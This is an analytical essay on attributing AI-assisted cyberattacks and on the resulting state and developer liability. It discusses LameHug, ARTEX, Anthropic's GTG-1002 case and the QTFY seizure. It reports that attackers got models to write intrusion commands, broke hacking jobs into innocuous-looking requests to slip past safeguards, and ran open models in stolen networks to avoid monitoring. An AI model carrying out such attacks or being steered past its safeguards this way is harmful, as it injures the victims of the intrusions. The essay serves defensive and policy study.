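*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, divides attribution into three levels. The technical level covers how the intruder got in and with what tools. The operational level covers how the parts of the campaign fit together, what skills and money it required, and what the intruder was looking for. The strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Answers generally become less certain from the technical level to the strategic. A disk image can establish which program ran on a given night, but a victim's computer is unlikely to contain a record of a foreign ministry ordering the attack.

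Analysts usually group intrusions that share unusual features into a cluster and give it a code name before they try to connect it to an organisation or a country. Each security company defines its own clusters, which is why one Russian group is known as APT28, Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard and UAC-0001.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Private malware, coding habits or encryption keys that recur in several attacks | Groups share, sell and steal tools |
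| Infrastructure | Servers, domains and registration details that recur | Attackers send traffic through other people's machines |
| Working hours | Activity that follows the office day and holidays of one country | Neighbouring countries share a time zone, and an AI agent can work all night |
| Language | Notes, file names or prompts in the operator's own language | Several countries may share the language, and anyone can plant a few words |
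| Targets | Whose secrets the attacker took, and who would want them | Several states may want the same secrets, and criminals sell to states |
| Intelligence sources | Intercepted messages, informants, access to the attacker's own network | Outsiders usually can't check them |

A conclusion is stronger when independent kinds of evidence support it. But Chinese prompts, Chinese file names and a Chinese control panel on one server may all reflect a single choice by one person.

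American intelligence agencies express high confidence in a judgment only when it rests on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Agencies can rate the same conclusion differently. In January 2017, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had wanted to improve Donald Trump's election chances, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence.

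Attackers sometimes plant evidence to incriminate someone else, which is called a false flag. In February 2018 malware disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of the malware file matched malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the matching part, a record that the compiler adds automatically, described an older compiler than the one that built the program. Somebody had copied it from a Lazarus file. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

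That forgery failed because it was inconsistent with the rest of the file. An operator today could easily plant more consistent false evidence by installing a Chinese tool, choosing a Chinese model and having a model translate the prompts into Chinese. The Chinese-language instructions in the South Korean bank case are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they would have been ten years ago, though most operators probably don't do this.

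### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to executive government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The sender used a hijacked email account and attached a ZIP archive, named to look like a PDF, containing malware that CERT-UA called LameHug. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes it as the first known malware to build a language model directly into its attack.

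LameHug worked in four steps, according to The Hacker News and SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency to which CERT-UA belongs:

1. The victim opened the attachment, which started a program written in Python.
2. The program sent a stored description of a task to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba that Hugging Face was running as an online service.
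3. The model replied with Windows commands, which the program carried out. They listed the computer's hardware, running processes and network connections, and collected documents from the user's main folders.
4. The program sent the results to a server that the attackers controlled.

A programmer could have done most of the model's work in advance, since the tasks never changed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya estimates in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that the model may have saved the attackers a few hours. Cato Networks, a security company, found several versions of the malware, about 270 Hugging Face access tokens and little effort to avoid detection. It concluded that the group was trying out AI on Ukrainian targets rather than mounting a full operation. When CERT-UA disclosed the malware, nobody knew how well the attack had worked.

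CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a group it says Russian special services control. Mishcon de Reya points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons. Ukraine knows this group well after years of attacks, but it is also at war with Russia, so an outsider would want to see some of the evidence. Google later attributed the same malware to APT28, which supports CERT-UA's attribution. MITRE records the attribution without a confidence level, so a reader who starts there wouldn't know that CERT-UA had only moderate confidence.

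The model's Chinese origin gave investigators no particular reason to suspect China. The model would appeal to a hacker anywhere because it was free, good at code and available through an American service that many offices use, so requests to it would blend in with ordinary traffic. The American host may have had more useful evidence than the Chinese developer, because each access token belongs to an account, though the account may have been stolen.

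### What a model's nationality is worth

An investigator learns little about where an operator comes from by identifying the model's country of origin. Suppose, using invented figures, that she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an operator comes from country A, and that 80 per cent of operators from A use A's models, as do 50 per cent of operators from elsewhere. If she then discovers that the operator used one of A's models, her estimate should rise to about 52 per cent.

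Out of 1,000 such operators, 400 would come from A, and 320 of those would use A's models. Of the 600 from elsewhere, 300 would use them. So 320 of the 620 operators using A's models, or about 52 per cent, would come from A. The discovery raises her estimate from 40 per cent to about 52, which is not enough to justify accusing A.

The result depends mostly on how many outsiders use the same models. If only 5 per cent of them did, 30 of the 350 users would be outsiders, and the estimate would rise to 91 per cent. A private tool that only one group has ever used can therefore be excellent evidence, but a popular open-weight model is poor evidence and gets weaker as more people use it.

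The real percentages are unknown, but Chinese models are clearly popular with attackers. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) covers the Chinese-built agent tool that the South Korean bank hacker used. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. These advantages are not specific to Chinese operators.

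An attacker's use of ARTEX is also a reason to consider Chinese groups, but a weak one. In December 2026, US officials said that hackers tied to China were most likely behind recent breaches of government networks, including systems used by the CIA and FBI. The New York Post treated the use of ARTEX in three attacks as a major sign of Chinese involvement, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). But by then researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and North Korean groups were using the tool too.

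Officials apparently had more evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that their confidence had grown since the first signs in November, and that the security firm SpyCloud had studied a server the hackers seem to have rented. The officials were quite confident of Chinese involvement in the breach of the intelligence system that the CIA uses, but called it only likely in the attack on the FBI's crime database.

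### What hosted providers can see

In the best-documented case of a provider catching a state-linked group, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in September 2025 and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002. The group was trying to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. In November it published a report that attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

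Anthropic's records showed how the attackers divided the work between people and Claude. The victims' computers would have revealed little of this. According to Lawfare, people managed the operation, deciding when to move from reconnaissance to attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude did most of the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations says the hackers split the job into small requests that each looked legitimate. A provider therefore has to examine patterns across many requests to notice such an attack.

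Just Security argues that the campaign was discovered and stopped only because the hackers used a proprietary model. That is probably right about the timing, though some victims might have found the intruders later. Anthropic's attribution to China is harder to assess because its report contained no technical indicators that other companies could compare with their own data. A provider's logs can give it excellent evidence for an attribution that outsiders must still take largely on trust.

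Attackers seem to value the lack of oversight that open-weight models allow. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports Google's claim that China-linked hackers have installed open models on cloud networks they had broken into, avoiding commercial services that might monitor them. The victim unknowingly pays for the computing power. Investigators do have a chance to find the model, since the owner of the machine it runs on would presumably cooperate. China's embassy rejected the allegations.

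### Whether missing logs protect the attacker

Kang Lee argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, partly because Chinese AI companies don't report misuse. As hackers turn to those companies' models, the authorities miss attacks they might otherwise have learned about, and the number of attacks keeps growing.

Lee's main evidence is TeamT5's finding, made public in August 2026, that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI. The groups used AI models to write code that exploits software flaws and to gather a thousand internet addresses. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek as fairly powerful, with very weak safeguards against hacking.

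Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5's researchers could not always identify the model, yet still identified the users as state-affiliated Chinese groups. The researchers must at least sometimes have relied on evidence other than the model's records, which counts against the stronger version of Lee's argument.

An American case from the same week shows how much investigators can establish without such records. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and FBI seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable machines. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, explains that QTRouter passed attackers' traffic through hacked household and office devices, so that an attack could seem to come from another country or from someone near the victim.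 According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026), a state-sponsored group called QTFY built and ran both platforms. The group worked for a company in Nanjing, and its victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

The public account of the evidence has three main parts:

- **Traffic.** The American telecoms company Lumen carries a large share of the world's internet traffic and could see QTFY's connections from the middle of the network. The group had hidden them inside a commercial Chinese proxy service with many ordinary customers, so victims saw little that looked unusual.
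- **Registration and business ties.** The pseudonymous security writer theclu5ter, in *The QTFY Hunt*, lists careless registration among the group's mistakes. American agencies also described the Nanjing company's links to units of China's Ministry of State Security and its employment of former soldiers.
- **Fixed addresses.** Both platforms had domain names written into their code. This made them vulnerable to a court-authorised seizure, as Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes.

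None of this came from a model provider. A group that runs DeepSeek privately still needs servers, relays and somewhere to send stolen files, and it can make the same mistakes with them. Lee's argument is therefore more convincing about detection than about identification. Without provider logs, investigators lose an early warning and a record of what the operator wanted, but they can still trace the infrastructure.

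The QTFY case is less reassuring if speed matters. The group had been active since 2018, and Lumen had tracked the network for a year according to Uren, or for more than 18 months according to a Lumen researcher who spoke to The Hacker News (2026). The FBI reports that some attacks with ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours. A contractor that runs the same service for eight years also gives investigators far more chances than a criminal who rents a server for a week. The seizure is therefore good evidence that a persistent state contractor can still be found, but much weaker evidence that a careful newcomer with a downloaded model can be.

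### Whether shared AI tools hide a group's habits

If many groups hand their work to the same agent tool and the same few models, their attacks may start to look alike. Security companies can still tell at least some of the groups apart. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use ARTEX, one such agent tool. Two are Chinese state groups, two are North Korean, and two have the provisional "Storm" names that Microsoft gives to groups it has not fully classified. Microsoft says they use ARTEX to speed up their existing methods, which would explain why it still recognises them.

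This is encouraging, but Microsoft's list of groups leaves out attacks that the company can't connect to anyone, so it can't show how often shared tools prevent attribution.

AI can also create new habits. Microsoft linked more than 100 phishing documents from August and September 2026 to Onyx Sleet, one of the North Korean groups. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), the files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, probably with an AI platform. Fast attacks also tend to be easier to detect. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools for government, told Nextgov/FCW that ARTEX's speed makes its users less stealthy.

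A more patient group can use AI to remove its traces. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, a group that uses AI to build its own tools. According to the security company Bitdefender, the group regularly changes its servers, encryption material and file names between attacks. Defenders who recognise one of its attacks may therefore fail to connect it to the next. Skilled groups did this before AI, but it took programmers' time, and models have probably greatly reduced the time needed.

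The traces ARTEX leaves are easy to remove or fake. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website, but warns that attackers may alter these labels. Modified copies of the tool also circulate under other names. Researchers at ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). If a group keeps using one unusual version, that version could help identify the group.

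One altered copy contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it, and 62 installations on the open internet were using that copy in early November. There is no public report that anyone exploited the backdoor. If someone did, they could launch an attack from a server that another person had rented, and investigators relying on the rental records would identify the renter instead of the attacker.

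None of these cases shows whether analysts now make more mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving analysts evidence from attacks whose perpetrators the researchers already know, some carried out with AI tools and some without, and comparing the error rates. There is also no basic count of attacks that relied on new AI capabilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell these attacks from ones that used conventional methods.

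### The decision to name a state

A government that is sure who attacked it still has to decide whether to name the attacker publicly. Rid and Buchanan write that attribution "is what states make of it" and treat communicating the finding as part of attribution. An announcement can warn other targets, bring allies together and prepare the public for sanctions or a prosecution. It can also reveal how an agency obtained its evidence, damage trade talks or create pressure for a response that ministers don't want, and it is hard to retract if it turns out to be wrong.

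Governments can also choose how formally to make an accusation:

| Form | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous briefing | US officials on the CIA and FBI breaches, December 2026 | Almost nothing |
| Technical notice | CERT-UA on LameHug, July 2025 | The malware and how it works, but not the reasons for naming APT28 |
| Joint advisory | Ten agencies from seven countries on a Chinese company, October 2026 | Detailed methods and technical indicators |
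| Court filing | FBI affidavit on QTFY, August 2026 | A sworn account of the evidence, with some details possibly withheld |

An anonymous briefing lets officials accuse another state without committing the government to a position. In December the CIA declined to comment on the reported breaches, and neither the FBI nor the Agriculture Department, another victim, responded. The day after the story appeared, the FBI published its notice on AI-driven attacks, whose summary refers only to "malicious cyber actors". The notice gave defenders technical help, but China still had no official accusation to answer.

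A joint advisory is much harder to dismiss as one government's quarrel. In *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA and NSA, 2026), ten agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain named the Integrity Technology Group as a company that enabled Chinese state-linked hackers. Their agreement doesn't show that each agency investigated independently, however, because allies may rely on the same intelligence.

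A court filing reveals more of the reasoning because an agent has to swear to the facts before a judge. But the judge can authorise a seizure on probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and the accused company is usually not there to dispute the evidence.

When an attack involves a foreign model, the announcement should also distinguish the model's origin from the attacker's. If Ukraine had said only that malware using an Alibaba model had attacked its ministries, many readers would have blamed China for what CERT-UA believes was a Russian operation.

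## When a state answers for the harm under international law

A government can accuse another state without citing any law, but it needs a legal claim to get compensation or to retaliate in ways that would normally be unlawful. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the rules for such claims in a series of articles, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted over decades. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts accept most of them as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and is binding on them.

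Under Article 2, a state is responsible for an act or omission if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. An attack may meet only one of these conditions. A spy agency can copy another government's files without clearly breaking any rule, and a private gang can do enormous damage for which no state is responsible.

### When conduct counts as the state's

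The articles contain four main routes to attribution:

1. The person or body is an organ of the state, such as an army, a ministry or a city council (Article 4).
2. The state's law gives a private body some governmental authority, and the body is using it at the time (Article 5). A company that runs a prison is a standard example.
3. A person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
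4. The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

Under the first two routes, the state is responsible even if its agents exceed their authority or disobey orders. Adoption requires more than praise. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not treat the original attack as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act once the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

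Most disputes about hackers would depend on whether a state controlled them, and international courts have used two tests for control. The ICJ set the stricter one in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. It did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the rebels.

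In *Tadić* (1999), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test to organised armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its military activity, even if it does not order each operation. The tribunal was trying an individual and needed to know whether the war was international. In 2007 the ICJ rejected the looser test for state responsibility. Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* also describes effective control as the test for Article 8.

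### State hackers, contractors and funded developers

A military intelligence unit is a state organ, so if it attacks a foreign ministry with an open-weight model, its state is responsible for the attack wherever the model came from. If APT28 belongs to Russian military intelligence, as Western governments believe, the LameHug attack was Russia's act even though the malware used a Chinese model on an American host.

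Ukraine would still have to identify an obligation that Russia had breached. International law has no general ban on espionage, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion that only copies files violates the target's sovereignty. Disabling a public service is a clearer violation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) observes that key sectors and services are beginning to depend on AI, so more intrusions may disable public services.

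A contractor that attacks for the state is a harder case. According to the American account of QTFY, the group worked for a Nanjing company with links to China's Ministry of State Security. Such links would probably not establish effective control. A ministry order to break into NASA would make the break-in China's act, because the hackers would have acted on instructions. If the contractor had chosen its own targets and the ministry had bought the stolen files afterwards, the break-in would probably not be China's act, since a secret purchase is not a public adoption of the theft. Security companies may call a group "state-sponsored" in either case.

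A state is normally even less likely to be responsible when criminals misuse a model published by a company it funds. The Commission's commentary treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. The United States paid the contras to fight and was not held responsible for their abuses, so a research subsidy is a very weak basis for attribution. Even if the release counted as the state's act, the criminals' later attack would not. The same rule would protect the United States if it funded American open-weight models, as the House chairmen want.

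The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research body, so its release of their weights might well be an act of the United Arab Emirates. The release would be wrongful only if it breached an international obligation. If a government ordered a developer to plant a backdoor in a model and government agents then used it, both the planting and the intrusion would be acts of the state.

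A state can also be responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act, but Article 16 requires it to know the circumstances of that act. Knowing generally that foreign agencies download a model would hardly be enough.

### Failing to stop attacks from home

In the fourth case, a state knows that criminals on its territory are attacking people abroad and does nothing. Its failure to respond may breach a duty, usually called due diligence, even though the attacks are not the state's own acts.

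The ICJ applied this duty in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court found that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the channel closely and lookouts could have seen anyone laying mines so near the coast. Albania had not warned the ships, so it had to pay compensation. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim can seldom investigate inside another state's territory.

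A related duty covers harm from lawful business. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned fumes from a private Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in the American state of Washington. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal required Canada to pay for the damage and the plant to limit its emissions and install measuring instruments.

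Governments that apply due diligence to cyberattacks generally describe it as a duty to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee success. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of official statements kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, includes an example from Austria. A criminal group in state A encrypts the files of state B's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. State B traces the attack to A's territory but cannot show that A's government is behind it. If B notifies A and A refuses to investigate, Austria considers A to have breached its duty.

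South Korea would be in a similar position if it asked China to act against the bank hacker's server in Hong Kong. It would have to show that the harm was serious enough, but it would not have to prove that the hacker worked for Beijing or identify the model. The seriousness of the harm is debatable because the known loss is personal data. Several governments require serious consequences for the victim state but do not agree on a threshold.

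States also disagree about what a state has to know. Norway also counts attacks that a state should have noticed, and thinks this is easier to show when the attackers use well-known malware. New Zealand would require actual knowledge. Austria, Norway and others deny that states must monitor all networks on their territory, but *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) treats a duty to monitor as part of preventing cross-border cyber harm.

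Limited monitoring for AI attack tools may be reasonable. Researchers have found exposed ARTEX control panels by searching the internet, and a government could do the same within its own territory. A panel would not prove an attack, but it could justify asking the server's owner questions.

### Which governments accept a binding rule

The statements that CCDCOE collected, mostly made between 2019 and 2024, divide roughly as follows:

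| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | Governments | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland | A state's capacity affects what it must do |
| Doubtful or undecided | Canada, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Washington still thinks a state must take reasonable steps once another state notifies it |
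| Less clear | Australia, China, Poland, Singapore | Australia and Poland write "should"; Singapore wants the rule clarified |

China's 2021 statement uses "shall" and is unusually broad, covering the use of a state's territory, or of computer systems its government controls, for activities that "undermine national security or interests". A government complaining about hackers in China could cite it to Beijing, although the statement does not make clear whether China regards the rule as existing law.

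In 2015 a group of UN government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on voluntary norms. Under one of them, a government that knows someone is using computers on its soil to commit an internationally wrongful act should not let this happen. A later group explained in 2021 that states are expected to take reasonable steps, within their capacity, to end an ongoing attack. According to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023), the main disagreement is whether the norm is merely voluntary or whether breaking it has legal consequences.

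Britain argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if a binding rule already existed. Canada, though undecided, replies that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a customary one. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, reject the all-or-nothing debate and describe a patchwork of protective obligations from different parts of international law. This approach is probably more useful to a victim, because an attack on a hospital may engage human rights law even if no general cyber rule exists. But the victim must still find an obligation that covers the particular harm.

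Under another 2015 norm, which is more relevant to AI models, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions in technology products. A planted backdoor is a good example of a harmful hidden function, but a general-purpose model that can write both malware and accounting software is not obviously a malicious tool.

### Whether publishing weights could breach the duty

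The rule from *Corfu Channel* fits poorly when a state lets a company publish model weights, because the attacker usually runs the model elsewhere and the attack need not involve the developer's country. *Trail Smelter* is closer, because it concerned a known company whose lawful work at home harmed people abroad. Some governments, including Costa Rica and Norway, think the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends beyond pollution, and Costa Rica expressly includes non-physical harm caused through computer networks.

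A July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice strengthens the case against the developer's state. The court said that a state can breach its duties by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The companies' conduct does not have to count as the state's, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate. The opinion is not binding and concerns the climate, but a government harmed by a foreign model could make the same argument about AI developers.

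It could add that the harm was foreseeable. Developers and government institutes can test a model's hacking ability before release, and it is widely known in the field that users can remove a model's refusals. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, which shows that a developer can recognise the risk and act on it. Israel doubts that environmental rules suit cyberspace, because a state can oversee a power plant more easily than a decentralised network. That objection is weaker here because a model release, much like the opening of a plant, comes from an identifiable company on a known date.

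States also have reason to act early because a model's release cannot be reversed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's risk of causing human extinction. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay if the damage may be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Their argument would extend most easily to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and it is much weaker for ordinary fraud.

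The developer's state would reply that publishing weights is lawful and often useful. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open-weight Chinese model to investigate its own break-in. The state would also argue that the release is too remote from the harm, because someone else may have modified the model, a criminal chose to use it, and that criminal might have used another model if this one had not existed.

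This second reply works better as a defence against compensation than as a denial of any breach. Under the ICJ's climate opinion, a court can find a state responsible without tracing particular damage to it, but compensation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Other contributing causes do not automatically excuse the state. The court noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to emissions, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much of a cyberattack is due to the original weights, a later modification and the operator's skill.

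The lack of an agreed standard is a greater obstacle. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains that the court found that the Paris Agreement, which nearly every state has joined, requires states to take measures over private activities. No comparable treaty specifies how dangerous a model must be before a government has to stop its release. American, Chinese and European companies all publish model weights, so their governments have good reason to resist such a rule.

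For now, an ordinary release probably breaches no international duty of the developer's state. A claim against that state would be far stronger if its government had seen test results showing that a model gave novices a serious new ability to cause mass harm, knew that no available model offered the same ability, and let the company publish the model. A duty to investigate the danger before release may develop sooner than a duty to prevent release. The ICJ already requires an environmental assessment when a project risks significant cross-border harm, and states could adapt that requirement to pre-release testing without agreeing on which models to prohibit.

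### Remedies and the cost of a mistake

A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. It must also make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying for financial loss, or giving what the articles call satisfaction, such as an apology. If a court did find that allowing a release was wrongful, the state could order domestic hosts to remove the weights, but it could not restore the situation before publication, so compensation would matter more. Article 39 takes account of the victim's own negligence, so a bank that had ignored a security update for months might reduce what its government could recover.

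Individual victims usually depend on their government to bring the claim. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and China, Russia and the United States have not given general consent. A victim who sues the foreign state in a national court faces the problem of state immunity.

Without a court, an injured state may turn to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that pressure the responsible state to meet its obligations. It might suspend a commitment under a treaty, for example. The articles set several limits:

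- The injured state must first demand compliance, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measures must be temporary, reversible as far as possible and proportionate to the injury.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They must end once the other state has complied.

Denmark, France and Switzerland accept countermeasures against a state that fails to exercise due diligence. To be proportionate, they must take account of what that state did wrong. Ignoring a warning about criminals is normally less serious than sending them, so the response should usually be milder.

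A government that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. If Ukraine had mistakenly blamed China for LameHug and suspended a treaty commitment to it, the suspension would have been a wrongful act, even if the mistake was honest. A claim based on due diligence reduces the risk, because the injured state has to prove where the attack came from but not who ordered it. But the apparent origin can be misleading. QTRouter sent attacks through hacked devices in other countries, whose governments may have known nothing about them.

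A government that is unsure whether another state is responsible can respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or cancelling a visit. These acts do not require a legal finding of responsibility, so a government that makes a mistake suffers embarrassment and loses goodwill but is not normally liable.

### Compensation without finding who was at fault

International compensation schemes can pay victims without first deciding which state or company did wrong. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks what a scheme for cross-border AI harm could learn from vaccines, nuclear power, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran chooses not to propose a specific institution, but thinks an effective system would probably combine strict liability (liability without proof of fault), shared funds, rules that direct claims to one party, and international risk-sharing.

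The nuclear regime is the most detailed model. Under the Paris Convention, a reactor's operator is liable for an accident regardless of fault, and victims bring their claims against the operator alone. Tran describes three layers of funding: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly. The total of €1.5 billion gives victims a predictable source of payment, and insurers know the limit of their exposure.

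It is much less clear who should take the operator's place for an open-weight model. The person running the model may be an anonymous criminal, and the developer does not control the copies and may earn nothing from them. An integrator is easier to find, but many attacks do not involve one. Tran warns that small firms, especially in poorer countries, may be unable to carry the whole risk. Nuclear regulators also know where every reactor is, but no government has a list of the computers running a particular model.

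Vaccine compensation schemes do not have to identify a single responsible party. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes paid people with serious vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. Governments had a strong reason to support these programmes because they wanted people vaccinated quickly. Tran doubts that the same reasoning justifies public money for AI, since taxpayers could cover the losses while companies keep the profits. Developers might also take less care.

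A no-fault scheme would still need evidence of what caused the injury. A vaccine programme can check who received a dose, but an AI fund would have to establish that a model took part and made a difference. In a case like the Taiwanese government breach, where nobody could identify the model, a fund might pay even though a lawsuit against a developer would fail. If an attacker had left no sign of AI, the victim would get nothing from the fund despite the same loss. Compensating victims of all serious cyberattacks would be fairer and simpler, but AI companies would reasonably object to financing the whole scheme.

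Environmental agreements show how hard it is to get states to contribute when harm is diffuse and responsibility is disputed. Tran recognises that rivalry between the United States and China makes this harder for AI. China also does not belong to either of the main nuclear liability regimes. A small fund among countries that already cooperate on cybercrime looks more realistic than a global one. It could collect contributions from hosts and integrators within its members' reach, but developers elsewhere would contribute nothing unless their own governments joined.

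## The developer's liability for harm done with its model

No international fund exists for AI harm, so a victim who wants compensation normally has to sue. The operator is often unknown or has no money, so her lawyer will consider suing the developer. If a court agrees to hear a claim against a foreign developer, she must still show that the law compensates her kind of loss, that the developer was careless or its model defective, and that this caused the loss. A claim over stolen bank data may well fail on the first requirement, before anyone examines the model.

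### The duty to strangers in American law

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Tort law deals with compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract, and in the United States it is mostly state law made by judges. A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm.

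Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk, including strangers. A patient injured when a hacker uses a model to shut down hospital equipment could rely on this duty even if she had never heard of the model. But judges can make exceptions on policy grounds. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to limit the duty in some cases of AI misuse, because a general-purpose model has more possible misuses than its developer can foresee or insure against. Some people in the industry want no liability for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

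The duty is much narrower for emotional harm and for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to her property. Ramakrishnan argues that under existing negligence law, a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent couldn't recover from anyone. The article proposes a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty might cover an agent that breaks into a bank on a criminal's orders, though the article's main examples concern models that misbehave on their own. No court has yet adopted the proposal.

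### Reasonable care before publication

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for this standard, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm.

Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care, although many tugs had none. A developer therefore can't excuse a release merely by showing that its rivals publish weights with equally removable safeguards. The paper also argues that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to judge what was reasonable. If so, when a developer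 signs up to a risk framework and then skips its tests, the victim can use that as evidence against it.

A developer can take nearly all its precautions only before publication. It can test what the model does once someone has removed its refusals, leave dangerous material out of the training data, give defenders early access, or withhold the weights. Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro would help a claimant show that such a step was feasible. A defendant could reply that the same ability helps people protect their systems, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems. Ramakrishnan accepts that publishing a model with strong hacking skills might sometimes be reasonable for that reason.

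Some scholars would hold developers strictly liable, however careful they were, at least for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to do this if they see AI as socially useful. American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

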